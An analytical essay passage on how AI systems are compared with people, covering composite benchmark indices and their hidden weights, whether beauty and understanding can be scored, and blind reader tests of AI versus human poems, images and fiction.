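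Hedden and Nebel prefer to reject the condition about relabelling because they think it rests on too narrow a view of measurement, as the drawing example suggests. When the examiners doubled the drawing scores, they could have halved the weight of a drawing point, and the AI system would still have been ahead. The reversal came from changing the unit without changing the weight. Their view seems right, and it means that an overall verdict is possible even with mixed scales. But someone still has to decide how much a drawing point should count, and Hedden and Nebel deliberately don't offer a method for doing that.

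### A percentage for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and a system that reaches 100% counts as AGI. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results.

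| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

With equal weights, a point for speed fully substitutes for a point for memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% for speed and 0% for storing new memories would get 9 points from the two together. He doubts that a system that can't retain anything new between sessions should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it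 scored zero for memory storage, whatever its other scores.

The list of domains also contains hidden weights. Memory takes up three domains and mathematics one, so memory carries 30% of the total. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the human taxonomy has six more domains, mostly sensory or motor, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out. Leaving out a domain gives it a weight of zero. They excluded these six deliberately, to measure the mind and not the body, but someone hiring a nurse or a carpenter would choose differently.

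This table shows how the totals would change under other weights:

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for each domain | 27 | 57 |
| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics; the rest equal | 41 | 74 |
| 20% each for the three memory domains; the rest equal | 24 | 44 |
| Sixteen equal domains, with zero in the six omitted ones | 17 | 36 |

GPT-5's total of 57% depends heavily on the weights, ranging from 36% to 74% as they change. No choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scores at least as high in all ten domains. The zeros in the last row are an assumption, but GPT-5 would still lead if the two models had any other equal scores in the omitted domains.

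This total can't show that a system is superior to people. Hendrycks and colleagues write that current AI is "far smarter" than educated adults on some specific tasks, but a system can't earn more than 10 points for mathematics, even if it proves theorems that no human has proved. The method can therefore show where a system falls short of an educated adult but not how far it is ahead, which suits a definition of AGI as matching people. An individual adult could also fall short of 100%, since the tests include calculus and judging musical notes.

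### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) without choosing a weight for each, according to its *Overview*. Not every model has been tested on all of them, so Epoch AI uses the results of models tested on several to estimate which benchmarks are harder. A model gets a higher ECI score if it does well on hard benchmarks.

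The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should therefore go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

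A computer estimates all the values of C, D and α together from the published scores. In effect, these scores determine how much weight each benchmark gets, because a benchmark with a steep slope provides more information about models near its level of difficulty. But the slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates AI models, not how much anyone cares about the ability it tests. The result also depends on which 41 benchmarks people chose.

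Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. According to Epoch, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini reached about 137. OpenAI's o3 reached 147 in April 2025.

ECI scores, like temperatures in Celsius, have an arbitrary zero. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 but could have used 30 and 50, so the scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Whether equal gaps in ECI represent equal differences in capability depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, since a different curve would stretch parts of the scale. The same gap can also produce different gaps in test scores. For models with ECIs of 169 and 174, the formula predicts over 99% on ARC-AGI for both, but 45% and 70% on a hypothetical test with the same slope and a difficulty of 170.

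The index doesn't show how a model compares with people, because it contains only scores from AI models and no point on its scale marks the human level. Epoch AI calls an ECI value, taken on its own, "an abstract number". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with METR's time horizon, which measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take humans. Epoch can combine many more benchmarks because it doesn't tie its scale to anything outside them, but the result is harder to interpret.

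Collecting people's scores would not be enough to add them to the scale. Someone who is good at visual puzzles but has never trained a neural network might well score something like 90% on ARC-AGI and 10% on WeirdML. For those scores, the formula gives a capability of 156 based on ARC-AGI and 118 based on WeirdML. A compromise of about 137 would predict the wrong score on both tests.

An index can also use human results without placing people on its scale. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts Epoch's method to research tasks in computer science and uses each AI agent's margin over a human reference solution. The human reference gets no index value because it has no margin over itself.

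### A score for jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start from human performance instead. They convert a model's score x on each task into a z-score, which is its distance from the human average μ in human standard deviations σ. They then clip the result so that it can't go above C or below −C:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ)/σ))

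Here C is a chosen limit, such as 3, and not Epoch's capability. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z′ values across tasks. A model with the same z′ on every task has a J of 0, even if that z′ is very low, so J measures unevenness rather than superiority. The average z′ is closer to a measure of overall superiority.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests, AIME for mathematics and ARC-AGI-1 for visual reasoning.

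| | Mathematics (z′) | Visual reasoning (z′) | Average z′ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics, the calculation is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. In visual reasoning, it is (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02. The newer model improved on both tests but improved more on the weaker one, so its average went up and its jaggedness went down.

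The two tests don't use comparable groups of people. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as expert, and people who sit the AIME have already done well in an earlier contest. The visual reasoning baseline represents people in general. An average of 0.49 therefore combines the AI system's distance from keen young mathematicians with its distance from ordinary people.

Using ordinary adults as the comparison group for both tests could change the results a lot. If they averaged 1 on the AIME with a standard deviation of 1.5 (both guesses), Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw z-score would be 8.1, which clipping would reduce to 3. The model's average would then double to 0.99 and its jaggedness would rise to 2.01, even though its answers would be the same.

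Clipping stops one enormous strength from outweighing all the other scores, and it avoids infinite scores on tasks that no human can do. Morris and colleagues admit that the ceiling is "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th human percentile. Any such ceiling still hides progress above it. Suppose one model has raw z-scores of 5 and −1, and its successor has 10 and 0. Without clipping, J rises from 3 to 5. With a limit of 3, J falls from 2 to 1.5, so the new model looks smoother even though the gap between its two abilities has grown.

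In the Gemini example, even perfect scores are too low for the clip to apply. A perfect AIME score of 15 has a z-score of 2.50, and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score has a z-score of 1.57. A model that made no mistakes on either test would still have a J of 0.47. It would look jagged because the human average is further below the maximum score on AIME than on ARC-AGI-1, measured in standard deviations.

Measuring scores in standard deviations also adds hidden weights. If people average 98% at recognizing cups, with a standard deviation of 1 point, a system that scores 94% is four standard deviations behind. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same 4-point gap is only a fifth of a standard deviation. Small differences therefore count most on tasks that nearly everyone does equally well, whether or not those tasks matter.

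Morris and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration and don't endorse the two benchmarks. Their profile of separate results is more informative than the average or J because it shows which ability is weak.

### If one common factor explains the scores

Defenders of combined scores have a good reply to most of these problems. If a single underlying factor makes test scores rise and fall together, the choice of weights hardly matters. In the extreme case, a system with more of the factor dominates one with less. It does better on every test, so every weighting ranks it higher. Psychologists have long found a weaker version of this pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g.

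The evidence for such a factor among AI models is fairly strong. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fitted a single factor to 40 test items and 733 versions of AI models. The median correlation between an item's actual scores and those the factor predicted was 0.88, and no item's correlation was below 0.70.

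But a common factor doesn't remove all disagreement. If scores follow bell curves, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.73 still rank about 23% of pairs of models in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.70 leaves about half of the variation in an item's scores unexplained.

Part of the agreement also comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 on almost any test, and Epoch AI warns that this raises correlations for benchmarks that cover long periods. The correlations are therefore less informative about two leading models released in the same month, which is when people argue most about weights.

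After removing the main factor, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second one, which it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same general capability can therefore have different strengths, and the weight given to each strength could determine which model scores higher. Kearns's study of reasoning puzzles gives another reason for caution, because its dominant factor disappeared after controlling for model size.

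Combining tasks into benchmarks may also make ability look more unified than it is. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the main component accounted for 67.1% of the variation between models when each benchmark counted as one score, but 32.0% when each task counted separately. Some of the difference is probably noise, since luck affects the score on a single task more than an average over many. The study also had only 16 rows of results for 5,896 tasks. Even so, a model's overall rank is a weak guide to how it will do on a particular task.

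A bigger problem for the claim of superiority is that these factors describe differences among AI models. People may have a common factor too, but comparing the two groups is a separate matter, as these invented scores show:

| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AI model A | 60 | 20 |
| AI model B | 80 | 30 |
| AI model C | 95 | 40 |
| Person P | 20 | 70 |
| Person Q | 40 | 80 |
| Person R | 60 | 90 |

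A perfect common factor within each group doesn't determine which group is ahead. Among the models, and also among the people, a higher score in mathematics always goes with a higher score in visual reasoning, so C beats B and R beats Q whatever the weights. But C beats R only if mathematics carries more than about 59% of the total weight, and below that R leads.

There is also no strong reason to expect the common factor among AI models to match the one among people. Among models, it may reflect computing power, training data and better training methods, whereas people differ in their genes, health and schooling. The common-factor reply therefore works well for ranking AI models against each other, but not for ranking them against people.

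If whatever drives the common factor keeps improving every ability, AI systems could eventually lead in all the tested domains, and the choice of weights would no longer affect whether AI or humans scored higher overall. Gemini's visual reasoning score rose from below the human average to above it in one generation, and its mathematics improved too. But between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose in only seven of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. Memory retrieval and speed stayed the same, and long-term memory storage stayed at zero.

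## Beauty, meaning and understanding as things to measure

Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains of general intelligence don't include beauty or meaning, although many critics of AI think that these are what make the best human work excellent. Their argument is short:

1. Beauty and meaning are part of what makes human work excellent.
2. No score captures beauty or meaning.
3. So scores cannot establish that AI is superior to humans overall.

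The first premise is true of novels and songs but hardly matters for invoices. Even if both premises are true, a large enough lead in the measured domains could make up for a deficit in beauty and meaning, unless beauty and meaning carry a lot of weight. A critic may answer that beauty can't be measured on a scale, in which case nobody can weigh the deficit against the lead.

The argument works better against dominance, since scores alone can't show a lead in every domain if one that counts has no scores.

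The second premise could mean that nobody has devised a good score yet, or that no good score is possible. Critics have at least five reasons for the stronger claim. People may disagree about the criterion. The quality being measured may depend on the observer's response, or on who made the work and why. There may be no precise way to rank examples of it. Or the usual scoring methods may leave out context that matters. Some of these reasons, even if correct, would still allow a fair comparison between AI and people.

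### Three kinds of meaning

The meaning of a sentence is the content it expresses. An examiner can test whether someone has grasped it by asking for a translation or a paraphrase, and AI systems do well on many such tests. The meaningfulness of a work is its significance for the people who encounter it. A gravestone with a name and two dates contains very little information, but it can mean a great deal to a family. Meaning in a life is a third kind, and people usually find it in activities such as raising a child or running a village school for thirty years.

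"Meaning" can refer to what words mean, the significance a reader finds in a text, or what makes a life meaningful. A reader can find significance in a text whose author understood none of it, and a person who understands every sentence can still lead an empty life. So even if language models don't grasp what words mean, it doesn't follow that their poems are meaningless, or from there that machines can't match what gives human life its meaning.

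AI and people may not be able to compete at living meaningfully. In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) points out that a Mozart concerto doesn't differ from the number five in auditory beauty, because numbers aren't the sort of thing that can sound beautiful. Similarly, if AI systems have no lives that could be meaningful, people haven't beaten them at living meaningfully, and the comparison has to be about the works each produces.

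### Judges who disagree

The philosopher David Hume observed in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but critics mean different things by these words. If one reader wants brevity and another wants ornament, a benchmark for "elegant prose" would have to use one reader's standard or average the two.

Hume believed that some tastes are better than others. He thought that ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton was as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. His standard was the joint verdict of qualified judges, who need good sense, delicacy, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

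To explain delicacy, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and call it good, except that one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them both until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Good judges notice things that are really there, even if there is usually no way to check.

Researchers could turn this into a method of measurement by showing a panel poems by people and by AI systems and recording which ones it prefers. Experiments with readers and viewers do something like this, but Hume's conditions are strict. A judge has to go over a work more than once, know the best examples of its kind, and ignore any feelings about its author. The last condition rules out both critics who turn against a poem when they learn that a machine wrote it and enthusiasts who admire it for that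 reason.

Hume also thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison, whom he considered far better. But many critics today would put Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* above anything Addison wrote. Either a very well-read judge got a supposedly easy case wrong, or the standard changed. A confident panel's verdicts in 2026 could later look wrong for either reason.

Hume put more trust in admiration that lasts, as admiration for Homer has for more than two thousand years. Poems written today, whether by AI systems or by humans, are too new for that test, so it would be unfair to count Homer's lasting reputation against AI.

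Hume accepted that some differences are blameless, even among qualified judges. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. A panel of twenty-year-olds and a panel of fifty-year-olds could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same poems without either being wrong. Their scores would still be informative if the researchers reported who the judges were.

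### Beauty and the observer's response

To find out whether a joke is funny, someone has to hear it, not just count its words. Hume reports a similar view of beauty, that it exists "merely in the mind which contemplates" things, and he largely agrees that beauty belongs to feeling, not to objects. But a quality that depends on a response can still be measurable. For example, a comedian can count laughs, and doctors ask patients to rate their pain.

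Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) argues that neither a rule nor a poll can prove that something is beautiful. Kant thinks someone who calls a wine pleasant should be willing to say "pleasant to me", while someone who calls a poem beautiful expects everyone to agree. He describes a young poet who is sure that his poem is beautiful although his friends and the public disagree. Kant thinks the poet should judge for himself rather than just adopt their opinion, though he may change his mind once practice has sharpened his judgment.

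On this view, if 70% of readers prefer an AI system's poem to a human one, researchers still haven't learned which poem is more beautiful. That seems right, since plenty of popular verse is bad. But a poll can be evidence of beauty even if popularity isn't what makes a poem beautiful. If calling a poem beautiful means expecting everyone to agree, then lasting agreement among attentive readers should be some evidence that it is beautiful.

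### Who made it, and why

Kant also tells of an innkeeper who hid a boy in the bushes to imitate a nightingale with a reed. The guests were delighted, but Kant says that nobody who discovers such a trick can bear to listen for long. The sound is the same before and after the discovery, so a score for the sound alone would not reflect the listeners' loss of enjoyment.

Part of the value of a condolence letter is that a friend took the time to think about the person who died. If the friend had an AI system write it, the letter might be better written but worth less to the recipient.

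The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, a 2024 New Yorker essay, that art comes from making many choices. A ten-thousand-word story takes something like ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging other writers' choices or by imitating somebody's style. But Chiang accepts that the film director Bennett Miller made art with an image generator, because Miller went through more than 100,000 images to choose 20 for an exhibition.

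This is a good argument that someone who types a short prompt hasn't done much, but a weaker one about the story itself. A language model also selects each word from many candidates, and Chiang denies that this counts mainly because the model has no intention to communicate, which is a claim about the maker. Readers can check the claim that the result will read like an average, because it is about the text.

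Some arguments rule out machine creativity by definition. Against Professional Philosophy's *More Creative Rage Against the Computing Machine* (2023) defines authentic human creativity as an organic process and infers that no machine can perform it. Under that definition, the quality of the poems is irrelevant, whether machines or humans wrote them. The argument establishes that machines lack human creativity, which their makers could readily accept.

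The condolence letter shows that people can offer something of value that AI can't, but it doesn't show that people have more ability. Shakespeare couldn't have written that friend's letter either, and nobody would count this as a weakness in his writing. The letter's value comes from a relationship between two people, which is a reason to want letters from friends but not evidence about who writes better.

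### Two poems with no exact ranking

Suppose that a careful reader compares a short elegy with a long comic ballad. The elegy is more intense, the ballad is more inventive, and the reader judges that neither is more beautiful overall. It's tempting to call this a tie. Chang's *Hard Choices* sets out a "small-improvement argument" against that conclusion. For the two poems, it goes like this:

1. The elegy is neither more nor less beautiful than the ballad.
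2. The poet replaces one clumsy word, which makes the revised elegy more beautiful than the original.
3. The revised elegy is still not more beautiful than the ballad.
4. If the original elegy and the ballad were equally beautiful, anything more beautiful than one would be more beautiful than the other. The revised elegy would then beat the ballad, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally beautiful.
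5. So the elegy is not more beautiful than the ballad, less beautiful, or equally beautiful.

Length is different. If two poems have the same number of lines, adding one line to either makes it the longer poem.

Many philosophers conclude from such cases that the two things are incomparable. Chang thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument uses a chain of small changes, and it also works with the poems. We could spoil the elegy one word at a time until it is doggerel. The ballad is clearly better than the doggerel, so those two are comparable. Restoring a single word surely can't make two comparable poems incomparable. So if we then restore the words one by one, the original elegy must be comparable with the ballad too.

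In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning seems to prove that one grain of sand is a heap, since removing a single grain never stops a heap from being a heap. The objection casts doubt on the claim that the poems are on a par, but it does not affect the small-improvement argument.

A sceptic about that argument can say that one poem is more beautiful, or that the two are exactly equal, and that the reader can't tell. Chang replies that someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie may find that neither tastes better, and may still find this after adding whipped cream to the pie. It would be odd to tell them they are wrong about which tastes better to them. This reply works well for which poem a reader enjoys more, but less well for which is more beautiful if Kant is right that a judgment of beauty claims more than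 the reader's own enjoyment.

If some poems are on a par, a single score for beauty must misrepresent them, because one number is always higher than another, lower or equal. A range of reasonable weights does better. Suppose that critics give each poem marks out of 100 for intensity and inventiveness, and agree only that intensity should carry between 40% and 60% of the weight:

| Poem | Intensity | Inventiveness | Total with 40% on intensity | Total with 60% on intensity |
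|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballad | 50 | 90 | 74 | 66 |
| Elegy | 90 | 50 | 66 | 74 |
| Elegy with one better word | 92 | 50 | 66.8 | 75.2 |
| Elegy with much more invention | 90 | 64 | 74.4 | 79.6 |

The better word improves the elegy under every allowed weighting, but only the larger revision puts it ahead of the ballad under all of them. This shows that a rough comparison can still have a clear winner when the difference is large enough. It doesn't prove that parity exists, because someone who thinks "more beautiful" is merely vague could accept the same table.

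We can also compare things without a common unit. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes things that lack a common unit from things that can't be compared at all. Milton's poetry is more beautiful than the verse in a birthday card, even though nobody has a unit of beauty. Chang also cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that we can compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a historian. A narrow lead for an AI system in a poetry ranking may therefore not show that its poems are better, even with enough readers to rule out luck, but a wide lead could reflect a real difference.

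### What a number leaves out

A teacher might give a pupil's essay a B and comment that it misreads the poem but asks a better question than any other essay in the class. A university that has never heard of the teacher can average the B with other grades. The comment is more informative, but mostly to people who know the class and the poem.

C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, argues that institutions routinely leave out whatever takes local knowledge to appreciate, because they need numbers that strangers can understand and combine. Ratings of poems have the same problem. Strangers might give 3 out of 10 to a retirement poem full of office jokes, even if it made the retiree's colleagues cry.

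Hume's remedy was to judge a speech from the position of its intended audience. Researchers could ask the colleagues to rate the retirement poem. But another office would have to rate another poem, and nobody would know whether the two offices used the scale the same way. Scores become harder to combine as they reflect more context, and researchers would have to combine them to show that a system is superior overall.

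In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) worries more about what metrics do to the people who use them. A relative of Nguyen's went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore step counters. The friends refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps. Nguyen calls this "value capture". People start with rich and subtle values, encounter a simplified version, usually a number, and adopt it in place of the originals. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, this also happened to Nguyen, who began to measure success by philosophy's rankings and grew so bored with the work that he nearly left the profession.

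Value capture can change the criterion even when the numbers are accurate, as the step counters' presumably were. Suppose AI companies train their systems to write whatever hurried readers rate highly, and people read so much of it that they come to expect good writing to sound that way. The ratings would then match public taste better than before, but only because taste had moved towards the ratings. Nguyen compares value capture to buying our values "off the rack" when we should tailor them to ourselves and our communities.

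### Solving and understanding in mathematics

Mathematics ought to be the easiest subject to score, since a proof is either correct or not. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics a week earlier. The medalists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

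The first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof of this theorem shows that if the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives (n + 1)², so the pattern continues. Another proof arranges dots in a square. Expanding a square with n dots on each side to the next larger square always takes an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots. Both proofs are correct, and a benchmark would give each of them full marks, but most people who see the dots also feel that they know why the theorem is true.

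Solving famous problems used to be a good proxy for understanding because solutions usually required new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The medalists fear that AI companies will produce answers faster than anyone can do this work. As with the bar exam, two things that normally go together in people may occur separately in machines.

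The declaration criticizes what the race to solve problems does to mathematics, including rushed announcements and missing credit for earlier work. It doesn't claim that people are better mathematicians than AI, or that AI can't understand mathematics. The medalists even say that AI could improve mathematical understanding. Someone who cites them as evidence of human superiority is adding a claim they didn't make.

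Mathematicians also disagree about the goal. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, to those who want understanding and value problems as a means. Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, didn't want to tell a large share of the profession, including himself, that its temperament was wrong. For mathematicians at the problem-solving end, the number of solved problems is much closer to a measure of what they value.

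Gowers still agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case that no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61) and then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and noticed that the new sequence rises by 6 each time. He then found a similar pattern for higher powers. His attempt would have scored zero on a benchmark, but when he later came across these sequences at school, he understood them much better because he had found them himself.

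The mathematician Peter Scholze, one of the 25 signatories, told Leiden University (2026) that the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding of mathematics". If so, how well people understand an AI system's proof after reading it matters much more than whether the system understands it. Researchers could test this by giving one group of graduate students an explanation by an AI system and another group an explanation by a mathematician, then asking both groups to use the idea on a new problem. The students' results would give each explanation a score, and the AI system's score might be higher.

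Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two replies to the declaration. In one, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind (not the philosopher of value capture), argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. They already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, such as the classification of finite simple groups, a landmark result in algebra whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. This shows that understanding can be spread across a community, but not that the community could do without it.

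M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded the number of papers. This looks a lot like value capture, which mathematicians brought on themselves before AI arrived. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without coming to understand them. The declaration gives no reason to expect this.

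### If nobody is ahead

A quality can be hard to measure even when there is a fact about it. An exact number of people laughed in Paris on 3 May 1820, but nobody will ever know that number. If beauty is like that, AI poems may be more or less beautiful than human ones, and we can't infer which from the lack of a score. In that case, neither the critic nor the AI enthusiast knows which poems are more beautiful, and their dispute becomes about who has the burden of proof.

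Suppose instead that there is no fact about whether an AI system's poem or a human's is more beautiful. Then neither is more beautiful. Chang points out that incomparability is symmetrical, and the same goes for parity. So someone who says that beauty can't be compared has given up the claim that human art is more beautiful, as well as the claim that AI art is.

Some critics can accept this, because they only wanted to stop people from declaring AI superior, and their argument does succeed against dominance. But many critics also believe that the best human poems are better than anything a machine has written. That can be true only if beauty can be compared, at least roughly, and then an AI system could in principle write better poems than humans. These critics can still say that a poem matters more because a person wrote it, but that is no longer a claim about ability.

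Parity also makes an overall verdict harder to reach. Brian Hedden shows that when parity is possible, we can go in circles if we infer that a system ahead in mathematics and not behind in poetry is ahead overall, even though that inference seems obviously sound. For example, suppose that four artists each submit a poem and a painting. Any version of the elegy is on a par with any version of the ballad, and any version of the landscape with any version of the portrait.

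| Artist | Poem | Painting |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Elegy, revised | Landscape |
| Ben | Elegy | Portrait, retouched |
| Cleo | Ballad, revised | Portrait |
| Dev | Ballad | Landscape, retouched |

Ana has a better poem than Ben, Ben has a better painting than Cleo, Cleo has a better poem than Dev, and Dev has a better painting than Ana. In each pair, their works in the other art are on a par. If being ahead in one art and not behind in the other were enough to make an artist better overall, Ana would be better than Ben, Ben better than Cleo, Cleo better than Dev, and Dev better than Ana.

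An AI system that leads in mathematics and matches people in poetry may be superior overall, depending on how large its lead in mathematics is and how heavily mathematics counts.

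## Blind comparisons of AI and human writing and art

To test whether AI systems match people at poetry, fiction or painting, researchers hide who made each work and ask people which is better. Since 2024, ordinary readers in these blind comparisons have usually preferred the AI's work, mostly by modest margins. Experts have been less favorable to it, and people often like a work less when told that AI made it.

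### Poems and pictures in 2024

In the best-known early experiment, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT had written in the same poet's style. The poets included Chaucer, Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson. Readers judged whether a person or a machine had written each poem, and they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 other readers rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

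With over 16,000 guesses, 46.6% is too far below half to be luck. Read points out in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that people could to some extent tell the two kinds of poem apart but had them the wrong way round. Porter and Machery's explanation is that the AI poems were simpler, so non-experts liked them more and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. If so, ChatGPT's poems were easier to follow than Shakespeare's, which is a real merit but not the one Shakespeare's admirers care about most.

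Also in 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander asked 11,000 people to sort fifty pictures into human art and AI images. According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, the human art included works by Domenichino, Gauguin and Basquiat as well as living digital artists. The typical score was about 60%, and the two pictures people liked best were both AI images. But Alexander had planned on forty pictures and added more because AI artists sent in so many exceptionally good ones, so the test compared human art with the best images skilled people could make with AI, not with average AI output. Participants in another study, *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, also liked the AI images more, though the researchers had chosen which human images to show.

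### Trained writers against AI

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a more demanding test. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing, and paid them $75 per excerpt with no time limit. For each excerpt, the writer had to imitate one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood, in up to 450 words. The writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage.

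Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the original passage that the excerpt was supposed to recreate.

The same 28 writers then judged pairs of excerpts blind, as did 516 college-educated readers recruited online. No writer judged their own work. Judges chose which excerpt was better written, or which was closer to the author's style. In the table, odds ratios above 1 favour the AI and those below 1 favour the human writers.

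| Readers | Prompted AI, quality | Prompted AI, style | Fine-tuned AI, quality | Fine-tuned AI, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.87 | 8.16 |
| General | 1.82 | 1.06 | 5.42 | 16.65 |

These ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. The ratio of 8.16 means that trained readers picked the AI excerpt about 74% of the time, because odds of 74 to 26 are about eight times odds of 26 to 74. The ratio of 1.87 for quality corresponds to 58%.

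Trained readers strongly preferred their fellow writers' work to a prompted model's, but narrowly preferred a fine-tuned model's work to their fellow writers'. General readers thought even the prompted models wrote better than the human writers. Clichés may partly explain these differences. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, trained readers liked the most detectable ones least, while general readers didn't seem to mind how detectable an excerpt was.

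The two groups also gave different reasons for their preferences. In a companion paper on the experiment, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found that lay judges often praised a passage for being easier to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. When judging the quality of prompted excerpts, lay judges barely agreed with one another (0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), whereas experts reached 0.41. The experts therefore probably shared a standard. It was also the standard of the programmes that had trained the human writers, which makes the experts' preference for fine-tuned AI more impressive.

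But the human opponents in this experiment were early-career writers imitating authors such as Rushdie and Atwood, not the authors themselves. They had 20 excerpts to study, while the fine-tuned model had the author's complete works. The experiment included only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, one per author. It also didn't test whether the model or the human writers could invent a style, because both were imitating existing ones.

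Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which of their favourites were by AI. Many had lost confidence in their own taste, and they began to say that writing matters for its process and intention rather than its aesthetic quality. Someone who finds that a machine can produce an equally good page may realise that they had always cared about more than the page, so the writers weren't necessarily changing their standard just because AI had met it.

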